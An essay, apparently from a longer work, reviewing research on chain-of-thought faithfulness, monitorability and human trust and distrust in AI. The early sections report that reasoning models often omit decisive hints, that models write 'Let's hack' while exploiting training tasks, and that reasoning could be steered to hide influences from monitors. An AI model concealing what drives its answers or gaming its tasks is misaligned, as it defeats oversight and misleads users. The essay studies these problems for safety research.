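Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions, the hint changes 200 answers, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of those cases. The acknowledgment rate is 50 out of 200, or 25 percent.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that rate for the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and a rate of 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), describes an example of such reasoning. The model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer is 4, and wrote a derivation of several steps, including some spurious arithmetic, that ended in 4.

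In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The table leaves out one kind of hint, reordering the options, which changed only 186 answers.

| What the hint suggests | Answers that switched | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
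| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorized access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% |

Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size had little to do with its rate.

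These figures are much higher than those from 2025, but they don't show that models have become more open about hints. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8 percent, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime, and that he used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

The measured rate depends heavily on how disclosure is defined. Young's main figures come from a single AI judge. When he instead searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three AI judges, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 percent, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 68.3 to 98.9 percent. Reasoning can mention a professor's opinion without disclosing that the opinion decided the answer, and judges can disagree about which mentions count as disclosure.

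Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. The title of a later paper states a similar finding, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026). A single faithfulness rate for a model therefore means little without a description of the test.

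Someone who reads only the final answer learns even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. He thinks the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

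### Leaving something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A text that omits a hint may still be accurate in what it includes. A network carries out many computations at once, and no readable paragraph could list them all.

In three small models, the hint test classed at least 80 percent of the explanations as unfaithful. Another test, applied to the same explanations, replaced the written reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the reasoning had contributed to the answer. More than 20 percent of the supposedly unfaithful explanations passed in many of the settings, and up to 60 percent in one. But passing shows only that the text affected the answer, and the text could still omit other influences on the answer.

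Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times, and estimated the probability that at least one of k explanations would mention the hint. With 16 attempts and the professor hint, this probability was close to 0.9 for Google's Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. When the hint came from tags or from black squares next to an option, extra attempts hardly raised the probability. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor hint is really incompleteness.

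The figure of 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds. If a model has a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint in any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one mention in 16 is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A user normally reads only one explanation, and in this example there is an 87 percent chance that it omits the hint. Whether the omission matters depends on what the user wants to know. A patient who asks a program for an independent second opinion would care a great deal that the program had copied the first doctor's opinion, even if everything in its explanation were true.

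One advantage of written reasoning over a heat map is that it can help produce the answer, because a language model takes in the text it has already written when it produces the next word. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in nearly all leading models, information passes through a fixed number of layers for each word. A long enough series of dependent steps has to go through the written text, because information has no other route from the later layers back to the earlier ones. The text therefore serves as working memory on hard tasks, though a model may write out its reasoning on easier ones without needing to.

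Even when a model needs extra text, a reader may learn nothing from it. In the experiments in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), adding meaningless filler raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.8 to 57.0 percent on one task and from 71.8 to 81.8 percent on another. The filler apparently let the model do more computation, which nobody could follow by reading the text.

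Korbak and colleagues see a model's written reasoning as a useful but fragile way to watch for misbehavior. Models that exploit flaws in their training tasks have often written phrases such as "Let's hack", which an automatic monitor can flag. Such monitoring could stop working if developers train models to produce reasoning that looks good, or if they adopt designs that reason without words. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

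Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using such reasoning also treat it as a way to interpret the model. In one of their examples, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found that it combined a rough estimate of the sum with other calculations. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

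The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is an author of both. Both groups consider written reasoning incomplete and want other checks alongside it. Korbak and colleagues want to catch some misbehavior that would otherwise go unnoticed, and a partial record is enough for that. But a loan applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her needs the reason that decided her case, which a partial record may omit.

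### Trusting the explainer on its record

The hint test and the test with three dots both test behavior. The researcher changes some text, runs the model and looks at the output. If a user believes a written explanation because the model did well on such tests, she has extrinsic trust in the model as an explainer. The contract is roughly that the explanation will mention whatever changed the answer, and the faithfulness rate measures how often it does.

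A user can check for herself whether an explanation matches her priors, which is one condition for intrinsic trust. The other condition is that the explanation describes the model's true reasoning, and for that she needs extrinsic evidence. Similarly, someone who reads a philosopher in translation can judge the argument on the page, but she depends on the translator's reputation for whether it is the philosopher's argument.

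How much a reader can learn from a model's explanation depends on the model's record of acknowledging decisive hints, meaning those that changed its answer. Suppose a referral letter names a suspected disease, and a program agrees with the letter but doesn't mention it when giving reasons. Young's totals give a rough idea of how much this omission lowers the chance that the program copied the letter. Models switched to the suggested answer in about 34 percent of the 29,880 runs with the five hints in the table. Excluding runs where the reasoning acknowledged a decisive hint, the share falls to about 14 percent (assuming that the reasoning never credited a hint that had changed nothing). The explanation is therefore informative, but a reader who doesn't know the model's record can't tell how informative. If a model acknowledges 90 percent of decisive hints, its silence is much better evidence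 that a hint wasn't decisive than silence from a model that acknowledges 40 percent.

A hint test can also fail in the same ways as any other evaluation. Results on exam questions with planted hints may not predict the model's behavior on referral letters, especially if the model recognizes the test. The developer may also update the model after the test. Zaman and Srivastava dispute that the rate measures faithfulness.

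Another experiment suggests that mentioning a hint and using it are separate behaviors. Nguyen and Cox (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, altered the internal activity of three models so that they mentioned decisive hints more often. The models still used the hints about as often as before. This is a promising way to get more informative explanations. But if researchers can change what a model writes about a hint without changing its use of the hint, developers could presumably also make a model mention fewer of the hints it uses, and readers of the explanations would not notice.

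### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also skip the explanation and study the network itself. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for signs that a model had settled on an answer before it wrote any reasoning. They gave five small language models four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each question, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, just before the reasoning began. They then subtracted the average activations for questions the model went on to answer "no" from the average for those it answered "yes":

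w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

If there were only two activations, with averages of (5, 2) for "yes" and (1, 4) for "no", w would be (4, −2). Real models have many more activations, but w is calculated the same way. The more closely the activations for a new question point in the direction of w, the more likely the model is to answer "yes".

On most tasks this predicted the final answer very well. The AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was at least 0.98 for every model on two of the four tasks. It was lowest, between 0.69 and 0.88, on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning improved accuracy most. This is consistent with the models working out those answers while writing.

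A barometer predicts storms without causing them, so Cox and colleagues also intervened. While the model was writing, they added a multiple of w to its activations x:

x + αw

A positive α pushes the model toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". The answers often flipped, in most cases far more often than when the experimenters added an equally large change in an unrelated direction. On one question about sport, a model switched from the right answer to the wrong one, and its reasoning now included the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Someone who read only the text would think that this mistake had led to the answer, but the experimenters had caused the change themselves. In other cases the reasoning stayed true, but the new answer did not follow from it.

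Cox and colleagues acknowledge most of the experiment's limits. They altered the activations right up to the final answer, so they may have influenced the answer directly rather than through an earlier decision. The direction w may represent a general idea such as "implausible" rather than a decision the model has already made. With a reasoning model, they could partly predict the answers but had little success changing them, so the results don't transfer directly to the larger reasoning models in the hint tests.

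This evidence also comes from watching what happens. Cox and colleagues changed some numbers, looked at the answers, and needed the comparison with unrelated directions to show that their method worked. Someone who argues that behavior is the only evidence needed could say that they simply ran more behavioral tests.

That reply stretches the word "behavior". Someone who opens a clock, moves a wheel and watches the hands is learning by observation, but she is learning how the clock works, which she couldn't learn by reading the time. Similarly, no test of their outputs can tell the two credit models apart, but a researcher with access to their activations could look for numbers that track ethnicity, alter them and see whether the decisions change. They should change in the model that uses an estimate of ethnicity. If "behavior" includes the results of such interventions, evidence from behavior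 is enough, but only because it includes evidence about the model's reasoning.

Interventions of this kind are therefore a better candidate basis for intrinsic trust than anything the model writes about itself. At present, they can support such trust only in the few people who carry them out or understand them in detail, and only about the parts of the model's reasoning that have been tested. A loan applicant who hears that researchers found no estimate of ethnicity in the bank's model is relying on an expert's verdict, which Jacovi and colleagues count as a source of extrinsic trust. Even the researchers cannot be certain that the model contains no such estimate, because it might encode one in a form that their method misses.

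## Distrust as more than missing trust

If researchers found an estimate of ethnicity inside a bank's credit model, a loan applicant who heard about it would probably come to distrust the model. She would believe that it breaks the contract "never consider ethnicity" and would look for another lender. Someone who has never heard of the model doesn't trust it either, but he doesn't distrust it, because he has no opinion of it and no reason to avoid it.

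### Definitions of distrust

Hawley defined distrusting someone to do something as believing that she has a commitment to do it and yet not relying on her to meet it. Without that commitment, not relying on someone isn't distrust. A University of St Andrews page about Hawley's work gives two examples. Its writer doesn't rely on a table to tell the time, or on friends to buy champagne five days a week, but it would be strange, or even cruel, to call this distrust.

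This definition is plainly wrong about Hilary, who is sure that the online retailer would deliver by Christmas but buys from a local shop. She believes the retailer has a commitment and she doesn't rely on it, so by Hawley's definition she distrusts it. In *Commitment in Cases of Trust and Distrust*, Tallant argued against both of Hawley's definitions and suggested a patch to the one for trust. The same patch works for distrust. To distrust the retailer, Hilary would have to believe that she could not rely on it if she needed to.

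Jacovi and colleagues give two definitions. On the informal one, which they adapt from Tallant, a person who distrusts someone refuses to be vulnerable to him because she thinks that he may not do what is best for her. In the formal one, H distrusts M contractually to C under these conditions:

- H perceives that M is not trustworthy to C.
- H therefore does not accept vulnerability to M's actions.

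Trust in an AI requires the user to recognize that it may let her down. Under the informal definition, which uses "may not", a person who trusts an AI and one who distrusts it could therefore hold the same belief and differ only in what they do about it. The formal definition replaces "may not" with "is not", which gives them different beliefs.

Neither definition mentions a commitment, so the formal one covers too much. Most people would refuse to let a spam filter diagnose pneumonia because they believe it can't, but they don't distrust their spam filters. The easiest way to exclude such cases is to count only contracts that somebody has a reason to expect the AI to keep, such as when its developer advertised it for that purpose. That brings back something close to Hawley's commitment, although the commitment would be the developer's.

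### Three states and the cases outside them

Suppose three freelancers hear about an AI program that files tax returns. The contract is "calculate the tax correctly".

- Dana believes that the program can do this. She knows that a mistake could mean a fine, and she lets it file her return. She trusts it.
- Emil has found that the program gets foreign income wrong. He has foreign income, so he hires an accountant. He distrusts it.
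- Farah heard about the program this morning and has no view of it. She neither trusts nor distrusts it.

The formal definitions combine a belief, which can be positive, negative or absent, with a decision whether to accept vulnerability. This gives six combinations, and Dana, Emil and Farah illustrate only three of them.

| | Accepts vulnerability | Does not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the AI can keep the contract | Trust (Dana) | Thinks it capable but declines the risk |
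| Believes it cannot | Thinks it unfair but cannot avoid it | Distrust (Emil) |
| Has no belief either way | Uses it without an opinion | Neither (Farah) |

A person who thinks the program capable may still have good reason not to use it. Suppose Gus believes, correctly, that it makes a serious mistake in one return out of 100. His affairs are complicated, and a mistake would cost him $50,000, so his expected loss from using the program is $500. He instead hires an accountant who charges $400 and pays for any mistakes. Dana could share Gus's opinion of the program and still use it if a mistake would cost her only $2,000, because her expected loss would be $20. Gus doesn't trust the program, because he does not accept vulnerability to it. Unlike Farah, he has a definite view of the program, but he doesn't distrust it either, since he has nothing against it.

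The more troubling case is a loan applicant who thinks a scoring system that every lender uses is unfair. Jacovi and colleagues discuss whether applicants trust a credit model only if "they have a choice" about using it. If accepting vulnerability means depending on the system, this applicant accepts vulnerability, and so does not distrust a system that she believes will wrong her. If it means being willing to depend on the system, she has never accepted vulnerability and does distrust the system. The second reading is much more plausible here, although the paper's remarks on risk favor the first for trust.

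Elizabeth, who had already ordered her dinner when she learned that the delivery company was usually late, is in the same position. One could handle both cases by separating attitude from action, as Lee and See did for trust. Refusal would then be a usual result of distrust, not part of it. Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude leads to a similar view, in which to distrust something is to keep questioning whether it will come through. People can do this while they rely on it, and often do when they have no alternative.

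The person who uses the program without an opinion has what Ferrario, Loi and Viganò call simple trust, as long as she doesn't check its work. Jacovi and colleagues would not call it trust, because she does not perceive the program as trustworthy.

### Trusting an AI to fail

Jacovi and colleagues also say that "distrust is trust in the negative scenario", and mostly set distrust aside because they consider its link to trust straightforward. The remark doesn't fit their formal definition.

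To see why, let not-C be the contract "M will break C". By the definition of trust, H trusts M to keep not-C if she perceives it as capable of failing dependably and accepts vulnerability to its actions, with some risk that it will succeed. For example, the biased classifier was right about only 10 percent of Group B. A user who reverses all its answers for that group is trusting it to be wrong, and she loses whenever it is right. She has made herself vulnerable to the model, whereas Emil, who distrusts the tax program, has avoided being vulnerable to it.

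The beliefs also differ, because a model can be untrustworthy to C without being trustworthy to not-C. A model that flips a coin can keep neither the contract "be right nine times out of ten" nor the contract "be wrong nine times out of ten", so a sensible user would distrust it with both.

The remark is true in a looser sense. Distrust, like trust, includes a belief about what the AI will do, and this belief helps a person plan. Jacovi and colleagues write that the goal of distrust is to anticipate when the desired behavior will not happen.

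### How distrust makes an imperfect program useful

Under the 2021 definition, distrust is warranted if the AI's inability to keep the contract causes that distrust. Emil's distrust is warranted because he tested the program on foreign income and it failed. If he had rejected it for its clumsy screens, his distrust would be unwarranted, even though the program does get foreign income wrong.

Jacovi and colleagues think developers should want users to have warranted distrust. An AI that keeps every relevant contract may be too difficult to build, and they describe warranted distrust as the mechanism that lets an imperfect one be useful. Suppose a program copies data from 1,000 documents into a database. It gets 98 percent of the 900 typed documents right but only 40 percent of the 100 handwritten ones. A clerk who does the work herself gets 95 percent of either kind right.

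| What the clerk does | Documents she reads | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything from the program | 0 | 922 |
| Reads 100 documents chosen at random | 100 | about 925 |
| Reads the 100 handwritten documents | 100 | 977 |
| Reads everything herself | 1,000 | 950 |

Because the clerk distrusts the program on handwriting, she can use it for everything else and get better results than she or the program would alone. If she only vaguely sensed that it makes mistakes, she might check documents at random, which would take the same effort and achieve almost nothing.

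The main point of Peters and Visser's *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) is that distrust is more than missing trust. A general drop in trust makes people rely on a system less, whether it is right or wrong. To prevent overreliance, people have to stop relying on it only where it is wrong, and for that they need reasons for suspicion. Peters and Visser add that the common aim of "appropriate trust" hides this difference, because if trusting a system is not appropriate, the user could be meant either to have no trust in it or to actively distrust it.

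Peters and Visser think the same confusion may help explain why studies disagree about whether explanations increase trust. An explanation can help a user recognize both right and wrong answers. Suppose a developer adds a feature that flags a chatbot's doubtful statements. Users' trust might fall because they see more errors, rise because they can check the answers, or stay the same because the feature affects only their wariness. A researcher who measured only trust could not tell what the feature had done. This is a proposal about what to measure, and they did not test it.

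They also cite experiments in which distrust improved people's thinking, though these experiments were not about AI. In one by Posten and Gino, people accepted more misinformation after the experimenters put them in a trusting frame of mind. But the psychologist Ruth Mayo calls a distrustful mindset a "double-edged sword", because it also makes people reject correct information. The clerk benefits from her distrust because she directs it at the handwritten documents. If she directed it at the typed ones, she would replace work that is 98 percent right with work that is 95 percent right.

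Warranted distrust can also outlast its cause more easily than warranted trust can. Dana sees the program's results every year and may notice if they get worse. Emil has stopped using it, so he may never find out if the developer fixes the calculation of foreign income next spring. His distrust had the right cause, but it no longer responds to what the program can do. The three-step test, in which researchers change a model and then measure people's attitudes again, would therefore work for distrust only if people who have rejected a model see it again.

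### Distrust of how people use a system

Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that some distrust has little to do with whether a system works. They imagine a program that estimates people's future risk of many illnesses. A health insurer uses it to raise premiums or refuse coverage. Independent agencies have certified the program, but a customer may still distrust it, and Paaßen and colleagues suggest several reasons why she might be justified:

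- The insurer has a financial incentive to overestimate risks, even if it doesn't actually do so.
- She has too little insight into how the program reaches its scores.
- A machine should never make decisions with such high stakes.

They define healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance toward a particular use of AI in its social context. It is partly rational and partly emotional, an intuition that something about this use is not right. "Healthy" adds the judgment that the stance is appropriate.

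Healthy distrust therefore need not be warranted. Suppose the customer distrusts the program's ability to estimate her risk accurately, but the program is very accurate. Her distrust comes from the insurer's incentives and would not change if the program got better or worse, so it is unwarranted under the 2021 definition. She could choose a different contract, such as "this score will not serve the insurer at my expense". The arrangement may break that contract, which would make her distrust warranted. But the trustee would then be the insurer together with its program, and the 2021 definition doesn't cover that combination.

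Paaßen and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann to describe people in the customer's position. A risk is possible damage from one's own decision, while a danger is possible damage from outside. An insurer that adopts the program takes a risk, but its customers face a danger because nobody asked them. Luhmann ties trust to risk alone, so on his view it makes no sense to expect people to trust a system that others have imposed on them. Paaßen and colleagues hold that such people can still distrust it. Their account therefore covers the loan applicant with no other lender, who is hard to place under the formal definition.

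The weak part of their definition is the intuition that something is not right, because a patient who dislikes all computers has that feeling too, and so might a doctor who resents a program that is better than he is. Paaßen and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that any distrust depends on trusting something else, and that people should judge the distrust by what that is. A doctor who questions a program's diagnosis trusts her own experience with the disease. A computer scientist with no medical training might question it because she sees an artifact in the image. The patient who dislikes all computers has nothing comparable to point to. Paaßen and colleagues concede that many people lack the knowledge or the social position to meet this standard, and that even those who meet it may have to follow the system's results because an employer or a welfare office requires it.

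They also consider the objection that healthy distrust delays useful systems and that an institution can't wait until everyone feels comfortable. They reply that the record of discrimination, surveillance and data theft justifies some delay while people learn about a proposed use and decide on it. This reply is reasonable for the insurance program but less convincing for a system that would save lives next month, and they don't suggest how to weigh the reasons for delay against the harm it would cause.

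If people accepted that nobody can trust software, they would also have to accept that nobody can distrust it. They could only decline to rely on it, which the insurance customer can't do. Someone who objects to talk of trusting machines could answer that the customer distrusts the insurer, which is true and probably enough in her case. But that answer doesn't help a person who is suspicious of a downloaded model whose developer no longer exists. Being able to express distrust of such a model may justify the risk that talk of trust makes other people gullible, but that depends on how people react to the words.

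### One scale or two

Whether researchers should measure distrust separately depends on how it relates to trust. Paaßen and colleagues report three models from a review by Jörn Basel and Rolf Brühl. In the simplest, trust and distrust are opposites, so less of one means more of the other. The second adds a neutral zone between them, which is roughly where Farah falls under the 2021 definitions. In the third, they are separate dimensions, so a person can have a lot of both. Paaßen and colleagues favor the third in principle.

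The choice affects how researchers score the Trust between People and Automation scale (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000), the questionnaire they use most often to measure trust in AI. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven are favorable, such as "I am confident in the AI", and five are unfavorable. Many researchers reverse the ratings of the unfavorable statements, so that 7 becomes 1, and average all 12 into a single trust score.

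If there are two dimensions, that average can hide a great deal. Suppose one person has hardly any opinion and gives the favorable statements an average of 2 and the unfavorable ones an average of 1.2. Another has strong feelings both ways and averages 6 and 6.8. Their scores are

(7 × 2 + 5 × 6.8) / 12 = 4

(7 × 6 + 5 × 1.2) / 12 = 4

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot produced the claims that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Participants filled in the questionnaire after each video, giving 2,970 sets of answers.

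The participants had nothing to lose because they were only watching recordings, and they rated the risk in the scenario with the good chatbot at only about 8 out of 100. By the formal definition, they neither trusted nor distrusted these systems, since they had no vulnerability to accept or refuse. The study is better evidence about how the questionnaire works than about trust under risk.

Scharowski and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well one or more unobserved quantities, called factors, account for the correlations between people's answers. They compared one model in which all 12 statements reflect a single factor with another that has separate factors for trust and distrust. The one-factor model is the special case in which the two factors have a correlation of −1, so the two-factor model has only one more number to estimate. The table gives three common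 measures of fit.

| Measure | Target | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (error, adjusted for the model's complexity) | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR (average error in the correlations) | at most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI (improvement on a model with unrelated statements) | at least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |

A two-factor model fits clearly better but still misses the first target by a wide margin. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report separate scores for trust and distrust and never combine them.

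In their data the two scores had a correlation of −0.70, whereas Jian and colleagues had found correlations of −0.95 and −0.96 and concluded that one scale was enough. Random noise in the answers weakens any correlation, but it cannot account for the gap here. Dividing by the square root of the two scores' reliabilities, 0.94 and 0.88, corrects for it:

−0.70 / √(0.94 × 0.88) ≈ −0.77

Part of the −0.70 also comes from the videos, since nearly everyone trusted the good systems more and distrusted them less. From the averages and spreads that Scharowski and colleagues published, one can estimate that the correlation among people who had watched the same video was only about −0.46. (Many people gave the bad systems almost the lowest possible trust, which leaves little room for trust to vary and may weaken the correlation somewhat.)

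The averages point the other way.

| Video | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Bad chatbot | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Good car | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Bad car | 2.06 | 4.95 |

Trust was 2.57 points lower for the bad chatbot than for the good one, and distrust was 2.50 points higher. For the car, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05. Failure changed the two scores by almost equal amounts in opposite directions, as we would expect if trust and distrust were two ends of one scale. They could still be separate dimensions, because a car that nearly hits somebody gives people reason both to lose trust and to gain distrust. But no event in the experiment changed one score without changing the other.

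### Negative wording as a rival explanation

All seven trust statements are favorable to the AI, and all five distrust statements are unfavorable. Some people misread unfavorable statements or answer them carelessly, and their answers can produce a second factor that has nothing to do with distrust. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this and mention questionnaires on usability and website appearance where it seems to have happened. They reply that for trust, unlike those topics, there are theoretical reasons to expect two factors. Those reasons make a separate distrust factor more believable, but the model's fit adds no further evidence for it, because two factors would also fit better if the second came from misreading or carelessness.

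Two earlier studies also found two factors. Spain and colleagues studied automation, and Perrig and colleagues ran a preliminary study of an AI that values real estate. Both used the same questionnaire, so its wording could explain their results too.

Scharowski and colleagues also asked participants about their feelings. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust and −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. Scharowski and colleagues count this as support for treating trust and distrust as two dimensions, because the correlations in each pair should have the same size and opposite signs if distrust were just the opposite of trust.

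But some people give high ratings to almost anything, and that habit raises every correlation. If trust and distrust were one scale, with true correlations of 0.29 and −0.29 with positive feelings, raising both by 0.12 would give the observed 0.41 and −0.17. For negative feelings, raising true correlations of −0.39 and 0.39 by 0.07 would give the observed −0.32 and 0.46. The mismatch is therefore compatible with a single scale, though the arithmetic does not show that the habit caused it, because any two numbers can be split up this way.

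A better test would vary the wording and the content separately. Researchers could write favorable and unfavorable statements about dependability, which belongs to trust, and about deception, which belongs to distrust:

| | Favorable to the AI | Unfavorable to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| About dependability | "The AI is dependable" | "The AI is undependable" |
| About deception | "The AI is honest" | "The AI is deceptive" |

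If people's answers group by row, the content matters and there is a case for two dimensions. If they group by column, the second factor reflects the wording.

Grouping by row would still not settle whether people can trust and distrust an AI about the same thing. Scharowski and colleagues illustrate high trust combined with high distrust with a person who lets a chatbot write poems but always checks its scientific references. Jacovi and colleagues would describe her as trusting it to keep one contract and distrusting it with another, which requires only a single scale for each contract. Dependability and honesty might likewise be two contracts. The formal definitions do not allow both attitudes toward one contract, because a person cannot consistently perceive an AI as both trustworthy and not trustworthy to the same contract.

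The organizational researcher Roy Lewicki and his colleagues, who proposed the two dimensions in 1998, meant something different. Peters and Visser describe their combination of high trust and high distrust as a relationship in which people pursue opportunities while continually monitoring the risks. A doctor might expect a program to find most cancers and use it for every patient, but still check each scan herself. For Ferrario and Loi, however, her checking shows a lack of trust, so she does not combine high trust with high distrust.

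Finding that trust and distrust have separate effects would be stronger evidence that they are distinct than finding that they form separate factors. Peters and Visser cite a study of websites that offer expert advice, in which people's general disposition to distrust was a better predictor of how risky they found a situation than their disposition to trust. They also report a criticism by the organizational psychologist Vaske that most work on two dimensions repeats common-sense assumptions without testing them. Scharowski and colleagues suggest testing whether high distrust predicts people's reliance on an AI better than low trust does. Such a study could be evidence against a single scale only if all its questions concerned the same contract. For example, doctors would rate how much they trust and how much they distrust the program to find cancers, and researchers would then test whether,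 among doctors who trust it equally, distrust predicts how many scans they check.

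## Experiments on whether people's trust follows trustworthiness

A doctor may trust a program to find cancers because of how many it finds or because of how its screens look. Asking her how much she trusts it won't show which is the reason. An experiment can show this, but only if it fits the 2021 definitions. Participants must stand to lose something if the AI fails, and they and the researchers must have the same contract in mind. The experiment must also change the AI's actual ability to keep that contract, as in the three-step test, which measures trust before and after the change.

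### Tasks that call for trust

The need for a real risk rules out a good deal of research. Someone who can read a short item at a glance and see the answer for herself doesn't depend on the AI. Only two or three of the ERASER tasks passed the review by Jacovi and colleagues. They set the threshold for effort at about 774 tokens (words or pieces of words), which take a few minutes to read. Items average 16 tokens in the shortest task and 4,761 in the longest, which uses clinical trial reports.

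Jacovi and colleagues allow that an easy task may call for trust if the stakes are high, as when a program reads the dose on a medicine bottle to someone who has lost her glasses. They also judge the use of an AI rather than the dataset behind it, so a researcher can make a harmless task risky by changing what depends on the answer. Experimenters mostly do this with small bonuses. A bonus of a few cents may keep participants attentive, but it is a weak substitute for the risk of missing a cancer.

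### Predicting a model and trusting it

Some researchers test whether an explanation has worked by measuring simulatability, which is how well people can predict the model's output, but predicting a model is different from trusting it. A loan officer who knows that a credit model rejects everyone from one postcode can predict those rejections perfectly and refuse to use the model because of them. A patient can trust a program to diagnose her without being able to predict the diagnosis, and she would have little need for the program if she could predict it.

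Jacovi and colleagues accept simulatability as one sign that trust has served its purpose of helping people anticipate the AI's behavior, but they point out that using it this way assumes the trust already exists. Simulatability also covers only contracts that can be observed in single outputs. For example, someone who correctly predicts every reply a chatbot gives still doesn't know whether it keeps her conversations private.

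In a 2020 study of how data scientists use tools that explain models, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues looked directly for unwarranted trust. According to Jacovi and colleagues, the setup was artificial, and even data scientists with some mathematical understanding of the models were prone to trust them without warrant. In 2021, Jacovi and colleagues still called research on warranted trust underdeveloped. Researchers have since run many more experiments, but most change something other than the model.

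### Changing the accuracy or only the figure for it

The easiest way to vary accuracy in an experiment is to change the figure that participants read. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) asked 196 German speakers to imagine that they ran a company and had to choose a program that reads handwritten digits. One program had a stated accuracy of 99 percent, but only 80 percent on validation data, a gap that suggests it had memorized its examples. The other program's figures were 95 and 90 percent. Participants rated the second program as more trustworthy, reliable and competent, by an average of 0.58 points on a six-point scale. This average difference was 0.70 times as large as the spread of individual differences (Cohen's d = 0.70).

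A hundred of the participants also compared two programs that had the same stated accuracy but different charts. One program had few uncertain cases, all messily written digits, while the other had many, including neatly written ones. People trusted the first program more, with an effect size of 0.52. When Newen and colleagues asked why, 36 people cited the number of uncertain cases and 29 cited whether the labels made sense. Relying on the number is risky because a program that is seldom uncertain may be overconfident.

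Participants in this study did not use the programs, and a bad choice had no consequences for them. The experimenters changed only the description of a program, not its capability, so false figures would have changed people's ratings in the same way. The study is evidence that people respond sensibly to test results, but extrinsic trust is warranted only if the results also depend on what the program can do.

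*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) summarizes an earlier study in which a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed themselves both substantially affected their trust, while the confidence score attached to each prediction had very little effect.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied experience in a representative sample of 418 people in the United Kingdom. Each person judged 15 predictions by a program that classifies skin lesions. Every prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. Participants could earn a bonus by estimating the quality of the predictions accurately, so misjudging the program could cost them money, but their own health was not at risk.

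The researchers randomly gave people one of five introductions to the program and one of five sets of cases. Only one introduction had a reliable effect on calibration, and only for ratings of single cases. It warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the program's output even though the lesion was the same. Calibration did not steadily improve over the 15 cases, although the researchers had predicted it would.

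The set of cases accounted for much more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did. This may be partly because Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the difference between a person's rating and the program's performance on the cases she saw. Suppose everybody gives a rating of 70, whatever happens. People who saw the program get 60 percent right are then 10 points too high, and people who saw it get 80 percent right are 10 points too low. The set of cases explains all of this variation, even though nobody's trust responded to the program's performance.

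### When accuracy stays the same and beliefs drift

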